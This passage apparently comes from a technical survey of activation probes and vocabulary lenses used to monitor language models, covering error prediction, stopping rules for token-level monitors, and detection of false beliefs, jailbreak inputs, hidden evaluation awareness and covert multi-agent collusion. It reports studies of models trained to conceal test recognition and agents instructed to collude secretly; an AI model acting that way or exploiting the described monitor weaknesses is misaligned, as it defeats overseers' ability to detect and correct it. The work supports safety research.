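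Even an ideal probe would make mistakes in such predictions, because models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A probe whose scores matched these rates exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.80. Before the answer begins, the activations are the same for every answer the model might give, so a probe can rank questions but can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

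### Before the answer begins

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to use a model's activations at the last token of a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all answering without randomness. For each model, they trained a difference-of-means probe on trivia questions only. The table gives each probe's AUROC on new trivia questions and on five other kinds of question.

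| Model | Trivia | Countries of cities | Birth years | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
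| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the text of the questions, using vectors from a separate OpenAI model. It did slightly better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but much worse on cities and simple arithmetic. The probe therefore detects something beyond the topic of the question, possibly confidence, since the questions to which a model replied "I don't know" had especially low scores. The probe did well with only 160 training questions, and 2,560 were as good as the full set of almost 50,000.

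The word problems come from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, and no model's probe did much better than chance on them. The same probes reached 0.78–0.86 on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone can't be the reason. A word problem takes several steps, and the model hasn't carried them out when the question ends. Probes trained separately on each dataset did decently on that dataset's own questions, which means that much of the failure also comes from applying probes trained on trivia to word problems.

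Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes directly on mathematics, using the activations at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the answer. For three small Qwen models, the probes' average AUROC on three mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.68 to 0.85, depending on the model and on whether it answered once or took a majority vote of five attempts.

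The probes did worse when the model reasoned for longer. For GPT-OSS-20B, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the share of problems solved rose from 87% to 92%. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the lost information may remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. But the network scored only 0.67 at medium effort, and with so few failures left to predict, these differences are probably noisy. A longer chain of reasoning also plausibly leaves more of the outcome undecided when the question ends.

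The probes predicted what people find hard better than they predicted the model's own success. On competition problems with difficulty ratings from student results, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the actual value was 0.83–0.87 for the human rating and 0.40–0.64 for the model's success rate. A probe can look good at predicting a model's mistakes when it mostly detects difficult questions. This concern also applies to Di Cicco's probe for code, even with the effect of prompt length removed.

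### How much of the question is needed

Probes seem to predict a model's answer much better from the last token of the question than from earlier ones. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict which multiple-choice option Llama-3.1-8B would choose, right or wrong, after writing an explanation. On CosmoQA, a reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens performed close to chance. Accuracy then rose steadily and jumped at the final tokens.

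The multiple-choice format partly explains this pattern. The options come after the question, so the model's activations can't indicate whether it will choose A or B until it has seen them. The experiment doesn't rule out predicting other behavior early, such as a refusal from the first quarter of a harmful request.

The early probes were also slightly more confident than the late ones, despite being wrong far more often. A monitor that stops as soon as its probe is confident would therefore often stop too early. Ashok and May avoid this by reading only the last token of the prompt and setting a confidence threshold on held-out questions. The threshold is the lowest confidence above which the probe agrees with the model's eventual answer at least 90% of the time. Below it, the model writes its explanation as usual.

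On 27 classification datasets, this rule cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. Many of the tasks were about sentiment, topic or toxicity, where a written explanation may add little. The rule also worked for some other behaviours. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, the probe made a confident prediction about whether the model would refuse in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. On a set that included unanswerable questions, it made confident predictions in only about 15% of cases.

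Ashok and May couldn't predict whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong, which seems to conflict with the trivia results. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions because a model can get them right by chance.

### The first tokens of the answer

Waiting for part of the answer helps, but often less than one might expect. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of false answers that can run while the model is writing. The detector is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters, not a linear probe. It takes the activations of all tokens at one middle layer and combines them by attention pooling.

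They trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's complete answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and then tested it on the beginnings of answers. AUROC, on a scale of 100, was 4.9 points higher when the detector read the whole answer than when it read only the first 5%. In a separate comparison on the same questions, a detector that read only the question scored 82.2 and one that also read the full answer scored 87.1, which is also a 4.9-point gap. The first 5% of the answer therefore seems to add almost nothing to what the detector gets from the question. On three other datasets, the full answer added 3.7 to 6.6 points for this model.

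The curve is hard to convert into a required number of tokens, because nobody knows how many tokens make up 5% of an answer until the answer ends. A detector trained on short beginnings might also do better on them than this one does, which would reduce the gain from waiting.

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used linear probes on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. After four tokens of reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.84. They could have achieved much of this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Half of the problems were easy, with 85% solved, and half were hard, with 32% solved, so knowing only which half a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77. Within each half, the probes' AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones.

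The probe's accuracy fell at later positions, mainly because the answers to the easy problems had already ended. Of the 1,500 answers, 566 were still going at token 512, which was also the length limit. The model can't have finished many of these, so the probe may partly have predicted which answers would be cut off.

Other models show no common pattern. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 after the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B and 0.800 at the end. This is weak evidence that waiting doesn't help, because the test had only 89 problems and the interval for the first step runs from 0.63 to 0.84. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores of right and wrong reasoning differed by 0.11 at the first step and by 0.38 later.

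### Forty-eight tokens without an answer

A probe that reads the first part of an answer may not be predicting anything if that part already contains the conclusion. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran into this problem with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin first cut the answers to logic questions just before the line marked "final answer", but in one set, 56% of the answers stated the correct conclusion before that line.

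For a cleaner test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens and excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then. Forty-eight tokens was the longest beginning at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, not a measured minimum. The probe also beat the model's token confidence at every length tried from 16 to 96 tokens. The probe is linear, but it averages over the prompt as well as the 48 tokens and uses three layers from each of the four passes. The table compares it with other ways of predicting whether the eventual answer would be correct.

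| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in the 48 tokens | 0.515 |
| Classifier based on the words in the prompt and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and number of logical steps required | 0.686 |
| Linear probe | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

The probe beat the simple text classifier by 0.118 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). But the fine-tuned language model did just as well from the text alone, so the result isn't evidence that the activations contain information missing from the text. The test set was also small, with 412 answers, 45 of them wrong.

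Question difficulty explains part of the probe's score. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe scored 0.683, and token confidence combined with simple facts about the question scored 0.681. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the interval for that improvement just included zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs, so something in the first 48 tokens distinguishes them. A simple text classifier ranked 75% of the pairs correctly. Both did well mainly when the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one, which suggests that they detected signs of the model moving too quickly to a conclusion. On GSM8K, the probe ranked only 53% of such pairs correctly, which is too close to chance to support any conclusion.

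Predictions can also improve abruptly. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes for a model's eventual decision stayed at an AUROC of 0.64–0.68 through the first three quarters of its reasoning, about the same as a text classifier, then reached 0.976 at the end, when the reasoning may already contain the decision. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), probes for whether a model would later write a certain marker instead worked best just before the reasoning began, with a median AUROC of 0.661. Many scores were close to chance deeper into the reasoning.

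A probe at the exact answer tokens no longer has to predict whether a future answer will be correct, so there is good reason to take a second reading there.

### Meaning spread over generated tokens

While a model is writing its answer, a probe can read the latest token or average over all the tokens so far. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that the average captures meaning better than any single token. They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B, asked it to imagine each scene, and let it write 128 tokens.

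Their measure needs no labels. For captions i and j, it calculates the similarity of their activation vectors,

K_ij = u_i · u_j

and the similarity of the two matching images in a vision model. The final score is high if captions with similar activations tend to belong to similar images. The score rose as the average took in more generated tokens, and eventually exceeded that of every individual token. Mixing the first, middle and last thirds of the text also beat using any one third. If a single state had collected all the information, mixing in others should not have helped. The improvement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the images, so it wasn't a side effect of averaging.

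Averaging the prompt's tokens, by contrast, was no better than reading a good token near the end. The prompt average scored 0.184, compared with 0.410 for the generated tokens.

These are not probe accuracies, so they can't say how many tokens a classifier needs. They also depend on what the model is writing about. Sentiment faded after the end of a review in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, where the models simply continued the text. In the caption experiment, the prompt kept the model on the subject. An average over generated tokens therefore looks most promising when the reply is about the property of interest. It is cheap to maintain, because a monitor can update the average activation m after each new token without storing the old ones:

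m_t = m_{t−1} + (h_t − m_{t−1})/t

### Setting a stopping rule

A monitor that checks its probe after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. The replies in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) are about 120 tokens long. Keeping false alarms to 1% of such replies requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token.

A monitor stops fewer harmless replies if it requires more than one flagged token, and fewer still if those tokens must be consecutive. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops the reply once it has flagged k tokens anywhere in it. The rule in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) requires k positive readings in a row, with k = 2 as a good compromise. Suppose a probe has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless token, independently of the others. With k = 2, the first rule would stop about 80% of harmless 300-token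 replies, and the second about 3%. Real errors tend to occur close together, so in practice the second rule would stop more than 3%.

Both rules ignore how high the scores are. A standard method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence and goes back to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p₁(s_t)/p₀(s_t)))

Here p₁(s_t) is how likely the score s_t is for a harmful token, and p₀(s_t) is how likely it is for a harmless one. The monitor stops the reply when S reaches a threshold h. In the toy model of averaging with μ/σ = 0.5, the logarithm is s_t/σ. If seven tokens contribute −0.8, 0.3, −0.6, 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 and 2.0, the total S is 0, 0.3, 0, 1.2, 2.1, 3.6 and 5.6 after each token. With h = 5, the monitor stops the reply at the seventh token. If the harmful passage began at the fourth token, four harmful tokens have appeared by then.

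Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) expresses this kind of trade-off as a single quantity to maximise, α times the reward for a correct verdict minus (1 − α) times the penalty for delay. A person choosing h can do the same with rough penalties for false alarms and delay. The next table assumes that interrupting a harmless reply is as bad as letting ten harmful tokens through. It uses a standard approximation for CUSUM and assumes that token errors are independent, replies are 300 tokens long, and harmful passages are long enough to trigger the alarm.

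| Threshold h | Harmless replies stopped | Average delay in tokens | Cost per 100 replies, 1 harmful | Cost per 100 replies, 50 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 6.4 | 917 | 778 |
| 5 | 27% | 10.3 | 282 | 654 |
| 7 | 4.2% | 14.3 | 56 | 738 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 20.3 | 22 | 1,018 |
| 12 | 0.03% | 24.3 | 25 | 1,217 |

For h = 7 and one harmful reply in 100, the total penalty is 99 × 0.042 × 10 for false alarms plus 14.3 for the delay, or about 56. The best threshold in the table is 10 when harmful replies are rare and 5 when they make up half of all replies, so the same probe can need twice as many tokens in one setting as in another. Raising h by 2 adds about four tokens of delay and divides the false alarm rate by about seven.

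Real token scores are correlated, so the false-alarm column would be too optimistic for a real probe. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a way around this. Its own score counts expressions of uncertainty, but the method works for any score, including S:

1. Run the monitor on n harmless replies without stopping any of them, and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose an acceptable share α of harmless replies to interrupt.
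3. Sort the recorded maxima and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounded up to a whole number.

With 999 harmless replies and α = 1%, k is 990. A new harmless reply then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, however strongly its tokens are correlated. This guarantee requires new replies to resemble the old ones, including in length. The delay must be measured separately on harmful replies, and that test should also count the replies the monitor never catches.

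Those misses can be the larger problem. Itkin tested several detectors that look for the start of a made-up passage using features of the text and the model's token probabilities instead of activations. When allowed about one false alarm per reply, they caught only 21–40% of the cases. In the cases they caught, a linear classifier took 31 tokens on average to raise the alarm, and the best CUSUM detector took 11.5. Counting each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the reply raised the average to 56–66 tokens. Most of the gain in speed came from scoring individual tokens better, which saved about 13 tokens, while adding up the evidence across tokens saved four to five.

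## Decoding one activation into a short list of words

A lens translates an activation directly into the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't need the labelled examples from which most of the probes described so far learned their weights. At the full stop of *The plot was slow, but I loved every minute.*, the strongest words might be "great", "enjoyed" and "slow", from which a researcher could infer that the review is positive. The researcher also has to choose how many words to keep.

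### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final activation by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row of weights for every vocabulary entry. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling before the output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method needs no fitting, but it assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates as the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) lists the known consequences: the readout is biased toward some tokens regardless of the text, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

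Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It first translates the activation into the final layer's coordinates:

1. Run the model on ordinary texts. For an activation at layer ℓ and position t, calculate how a small change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final activation at position t or later. This table of effects is a Jacobian.
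2. Average the Jacobians over texts and positions to get one matrix, J_ℓ, for each layer.
3. For a new activation h, calculate softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).
4. Sort the vocabulary by probability and keep the top k entries.

Suppose an activation has just two numbers, (3, 1), and the output layer scores "film" by the first number and "good" by the second. The logit lens ranks "film" first, with a score of 3 against 1. But if the remaining layers swap the two numbers, J_ℓ h is (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "good" first, with a probability of 88% (ignoring the rescaling).

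Averaging is a drastic simplification, because the true effect of a change differs from text to text. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain why it can still work. Let f(h) be the average of the final activations from position t onwards. If activations follow a bell curve, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear prediction of f(h) from h, so the lens approximates a linear prediction of the model's later states. In Qwen3-8B, the prediction's error was largest in early layers, where the most nonlinear computation remains.

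Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, so the list partly shows what the model is about to write. Others involve a few positions that affect many later ones or collect information from many earlier ones. When the team fitted the lens on only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects, it recovered the right intermediate concepts more often.

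A lens is closely related to a linear probe. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows, a word's rank depends only on the dot product of h with a fixed direction for that word. Without the weights of the final rescaling, that direction is

v_c = J_ℓᵀ u_c

where u_c is the row of W_U for word c. Each vocabulary entry thus acts as a linear probe whose weights come from the model instead of labelled data. A trained probe can choose any direction, while a lens offers only the directions that correspond to single tokens.

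### An activation as a sum of at most 25 words

The top of the list often contains near-synonyms, because their directions overlap. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also approximate an activation by a weighted sum of word directions,

h ≈ Σ a_c v_c

with no negative weights and at most 25 words. *J-space* is their name for all the vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. The usual way to find the words is gradient pursuit, which adds them one at a time and adjusts the weights along the way.

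A simplified version uses three invented directions: (1, 0, 0, 0) for "great", (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) for "good" and (0, 1, 0, 0) for "slow". For the activation (3, 2, 0, 5), the scores are 3 for "great", 2.4 for "good" and 2 for "slow", so the top two words are "great" and "good". The weighted sum also starts with "great", at a weight of 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves (0, 2, 0, 5), which scores 0 for "good" and 2 for "slow". The second word is therefore "slow", and the two words describe both halves of the review's opinion.

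The fourth number, 5, matches none of the words, so the sum leaves it out. The two words account for 13 of the activation's squared length of 38, or 34%. A trained probe could use the missing part. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) reports that in real models, too, the J-space covers only a small fraction of the variation in activations, and concludes that failing to find a concept there is never evidence that the concept is absent.

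The decoding also loses information because it doesn't allow negative weights. If an activation points away from "boring", a probe can use that as a sign of a positive review, but the sum can't include it. Names and ideas that take several tokens have no direction of their own. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate, such as whether the plot or the acting was slow. The list can be misleading when the task is to identify a text's language, since Bayazit and colleagues found that translating activations directly into words showed far more English than the task called for.

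The same decomposition works on any direction, not just an activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to describe directions in words. Decomposing a sentiment probe's weights could quickly indicate whether the probe has learned "good" and "bad" or something like "film".

### Counting words for falsity

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used decoded words to test whether a model treats a statement as false even when it goes along with it. At each token and layer of Qwen3-8B, they took the top ten words from the Jacobian lens and counted those on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, including "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", along with variants. The score was the average count over facts and over layers 16 to 28.

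The lists decoded from the original model at the end of a fact in the system prompt averaged 0.534 falsity words for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The difference is large, but averages over many facts don't show how often the score would classify a single statement correctly.

Sutradhar and Roger also fine-tuned the model to accept whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. Its scores were 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones, which suggests it no longer treated the false facts as false. Lenses fitted on the fine-tuned models gave the same result, which is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning changed the activations so that the old lens stopped working.

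Another test makes the low scores harder to interpret. When false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the count of falsity words fell from 1.74 in the original model to 0.31–0.34 in the fine-tuned ones. So training reduced these words even when the model wasn't told to believe the statement. The information may have moved to directions that don't correspond to these words, and a trained truth probe on the same activations would help test this.

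The score's link to behaviour was also mixed. In one test, a user challenged the model twice about each of 80 false facts. In a version of the model with additional reinforcement learning, the falsity score separated the facts that the model always gave up from the others with an AUROC of 0.79. In the version without it, the AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

### Longer word lists for evaluation awareness

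*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* adds up the probabilities of chosen words, whatever their rank, instead of listing the top ten words. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activation just before the reasoning starts.

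One version of the score used two words from Gurnee and colleagues, "fictional" and "simulation". Another used more than 40 words, such as "test", "benchmark" and "audit", and subtracted the score for more than 20 words about real use, such as "customer" and "deployed". The table gives the AUROC of both versions and of the best trained probe.

| Test set | Two words | Long lists | Trained probe |
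|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, real user messages | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| BBH, reasoning questions | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The long lists did better on all four sets, but their length may not be the only reason, because the subtraction is also new. They were also the best of 22 versions on these same test sets, which inflates their scores. The BBH results provide little evidence about evaluation awareness, because the first word of a BBH prompt predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

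The comparison with the probe isn't quite fair either. The probe learned from sentences in which the original model had said it was being tested, not from examples of the section sign. Its score may also be due to chance. When the researchers ran 12 directions unrelated to evaluation through the same procedure, the 95th percentile of the directions' scores at this position was 0.692, higher than the probe's 0.661.

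### Word lists against trained probes

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* offers a cleaner comparison. In it, some AI agents have private instructions to work together against the group's task. Just before these agents replied, 86 of 100 had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top ten words at one or more of 20 layers, compared with 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions. Each agent had up to 200 places for such a word to appear. The system prompts also differed between the two conditions, so the words may partly reflect the instruction to collude rather than a plan.

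The researchers then compared three detectors at the end of each agent's messages. The first is a trained probe, and the second scores words related to collusion. The third searches the weighted sums of words for a pair of agents that share words with each other but not with the rest. The table gives the average AUROC over four models with 20 to 284 billion parameters.

| Detector | Main scenarios | New kinds of scenario | Secret signals in a card game |
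|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| Collusion words | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |
| Words shared by a pair | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |

Labelled examples gave the probe a clear advantage on the main scenarios, though looking for shared words came fairly close without any labels. On new kinds of scenario, the probe lost much of its lead over the simple word score, and the two methods' confidence intervals overlap. Looking for shared words failed there, probably because the agents had different jobs, and agents with related jobs share words for innocent reasons.

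Davide and Collovà compared both lenses with a probe on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They wrote questions that contain a false claim, such as "Who composed Mozart's Ninth Symphony?", and looked at 29 cases in which the model answered as if the claim were true. For the lenses, they checked whether the true name, here "Beethoven", appeared in the top ten at any layer from 19 to 29. The probe was trained on 640 other prompts to tell false claims from true ones.

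| Method | Errors detected, out of 29 | False alarms, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | not measured |
| Logit lens | 21 | not measured |
| Linear probe, layer 10 | 18 | 4 |
| Linear probe, layer 28 | 14 | 5 |

The probe's best cross-validation accuracy was 77%, at layer 10. This isn't comparable to the Jacobian lens's 86% (25 out of 29), because the probe was tested on both true and false claims, so false alarms lower its score, while the lens's figure covers only errors. A method that always reported the true name as present would score 100% on the lens's measure. On the comparison set, the probe's 18 detections and four false alarms give a balanced accuracy of 71%, which cannot be calculated for the lenses.

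The tasks also differ, because the probe classifies a claim as true or false, while the lens check requires someone who already knows the true answer to look for it in the list. "Beethoven" could also rank highly just because the question is about a symphony. For a question about the *Mona Lisa*, the Jacobian lens produced the names of several competing painters at an early layer, so a correct name in the list doesn't show that the model represents the claim as false.

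With only 29 cases, the gap between the two lenses isn't statistically significant (p = 0.125), and neither is the gap between the Jacobian lens and the probe at layer 10 (p = 0.118).

The lens directions had one clear advantage, which was that removing them could correct the model's answers. Davide and Collovà took 25 cases where the model gave the false answer although the true name was in the top ten. When they removed the false name's lens direction from the activations, the model gave the right answer in 11 cases, while removing the probe's direction corrected none.

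### How many words to keep

The four errors that only the Jacobian lens detected show how much the cut-off can matter. The true names ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. If Davide and Collovà had kept 21 words instead of ten, the logit lens would have detected these four as well. A longer list would also include more names by accident, so the best cut-off depends on the number of false alarms, which they didn't count.

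*Silent Alarm* (2026), which measures whether models recognise danger in a prompt, keeps the top 100 words at each layer. The values 10, 25 and 100 come from different tasks and scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't show how accuracy changes with the number of words kept.

A direct test would train a probe on the decoded words themselves. For each text, it would take one activation, keep the scores of the k highest words, set all the others to zero, and train a new classifier at each k. The natural ceiling is an ordinary linear probe on the same activation. To see why, let M = W_U J_ℓ, so that the word scores before rescaling are Mh. If no column of M is a combination of the others, any probe direction w can be written as w = Mᵀu for some list of word weights u, and

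w·h = u·(Mh)

With the whole vocabulary, a linear classifier on the word scores can therefore reproduce any linear probe on the activation. Any accuracy lost at small k comes from dropping words, not from translating the activation into words. The full-vocabulary classifier might need over 100,000 weights, compared with a few thousand for the ordinary probe, so it would overfit more easily.

### Using a lens to decide where to probe

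A lens can also show where to apply a trained probe. In maze experiments, Dimofte and colleagues found that probes worked better at positions with higher loudness, the probability that the Jacobian lens gives to a set of relevant words. One of their probes on GPT-OSS-20B predicted whether the goal was to the left or the right. Its accuracy rose gradually from 0.60 in the quietest tenth of positions to 0.91 in the loudest tenth. Guessing would give 0.5.

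The trend persisted after the researchers removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it, so it doesn't come only from positions where the model writes "left" or "right". Loudness for words about the maze's layout didn't predict how well the direction probes worked, so the measure doesn't just identify tokens that are informative about everything.

Loud positions also gave more accurate results than punctuation. When Dimofte and colleagues chose one position per sentence, a linear probe for the model's next move had a balanced accuracy of 0.570 at the loudest position, 0.518 at the final punctuation mark and 0.509 at a random position. The probe was trained on random positions, so its training didn't favour loud positions or punctuation. When they measured loudness with the logit lens, balanced accuracy at the loudest position was 0.551.

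The lens alone predicted the move only slightly better than guessing. Choosing the direction word with the highest score gave an accuracy of 0.266 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.332 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A position can be loud because "left" and "right" both score highly while both moves are still candidates, and it takes a trained probe to tell which one the model will choose.

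All of this evidence comes from one kind of maze. The method seems easiest to carry over to sentiment and truthfulness, which have obvious words to look for. It may work less well for broader properties, judging by the researchers' second signal, the contents of any given maze square. Their probes for it did poorly at both loud and quiet positions, and they suspect that a property covering the whole maze was too broad for a single loudness score. "Misaligned" may be too broad as well, so a list for one specific behaviour, such as concealment, would be a better starting point.

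## Where probes fall short of the full model, and how model families differ

A language model can classify a text correctly even when a probe on its activations gets it wrong. The probe may read too few tokens, or it may read the wrong layer. The activations may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The model may also work out the answer only when asked, in which case its activations on the text alone don't contain the answer. Reading more tokens helps with only the first of these problems.

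### Finding the cause of a gap

A researcher can tell the causes apart by changing one thing at a time, retraining the probe after each change, and scoring it on the same test texts. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Setup | Accuracy | What a gain suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last token, middle layer | 84% | starting point |
| The same, but reading all tokens | 86% | too few tokens |
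| The same, at the best layer on validation data | 89% | wrong layer |
| The same, with a small neural network as the probe | 89% | information held nonlinearly |
| Linear probe again, on the last token of a question added after the text | 95% | an answer computed only when asked |
| Prompted model | 96% | ceiling |

In this case, the unread tokens account for two points of the gap, the choice of layer for three, and the missing question for six. These figures depend on the order of the changes, because a better layer can make up for unread tokens, so testing each change on its own also helps. Any gap that remains after all the changes may come from too few labelled examples, or from examples unlike the test texts.

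Nonlinearly encoded information has mattered little in most published tests. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), for instance, reports that a neural network classified failures on medical questions no better than a linear probe did. In Agarwal's benchmark, neural networks also scored near chance on the concepts that linear probes couldn't detect.

A small dataset can hide a nonlinear signal, though. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with two-layer networks on two datasets. With 565 examples, the network's F1 score ranged from 0.024 below the linear probe's to 0.012 above it. With 15,384 examples, the network scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by 0.007 to 0.032. The datasets differ in more than size, but if a network doesn't outperform a linear probe on a few hundred examples, that is weak evidence that there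 is no nonlinear signal.

One apparent exception appears in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), where a linear classifier failed in the later layers while a nonlinear one could still predict the label. But the linear classifier scored worse than chance. A probe that finds nothing should score at chance, so the fitting may have gone wrong.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests a series of increasingly complex decoders on 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 cases, and a lens with a fitted correction could read it in one more. A two-layer network could read another five, and none of the decoders could read the last five. The paper does not test a trained linear probe, which might have handled some of the five cases that needed the network. As a useful control, it also trains the same network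 on shuffled labels. If the network does equally well on those, it is memorising its inputs, and its score is not evidence of what the activations encode.

Some answers seem to arise only while the model reasons. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied single activations from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model answered directly. On average, 17% of these activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B led to the right answer. Activations from a few well-chosen reasoning tokens can therefore supply something the direct run lacked, or at least didn't use. Most of the activations didn't work, so position matters here as well.

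### Asking a question before reading

In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested the added question on GPT-4o and called the method "prompted probing". After each passage, they placed a question, such as whether the passage contained violence, and asked for "Yes" or "No". A linear probe then read the last token before the reply. They compared this probe with one that read the passage alone and with the model's own answer, scored by how strongly the model favoured "Yes" over "No".

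The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, positive film reviews and correct answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Adding the question helped most when there were few labelled examples. With enough examples, even the probe on the passage alone could beat the model's own answer. The best layer was about 75% of the way through the model, and averaging over tokens worked much worse than reading only the last token.

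The probes beat the model's answers by a wide margin on SimpleQA, but a probe could do well on this test by recognising questions that GPT-4o finds hard, without judging the answer. Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong, so the label depends only on the question.

Tillman and Mossing acknowledge that the comparison also put the prompted model at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they put little effort into the prompts and didn't let the model reason before answering. They add that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on other data, matched or slightly beat their best methods. Combining the probe's score with the prompted model's answer was hardly better than using the stronger of the two alone, so both probably use much the same information.

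David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested whether the question makes the model compute something new by varying what they added after a user's message. They trained linear probes to detect malicious inputs, such as attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and always evaluated them on a dataset that they hadn't been trained on. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points out of 100, compared with adding nothing, averaged over nine datasets.

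| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the message by its length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the message by its grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
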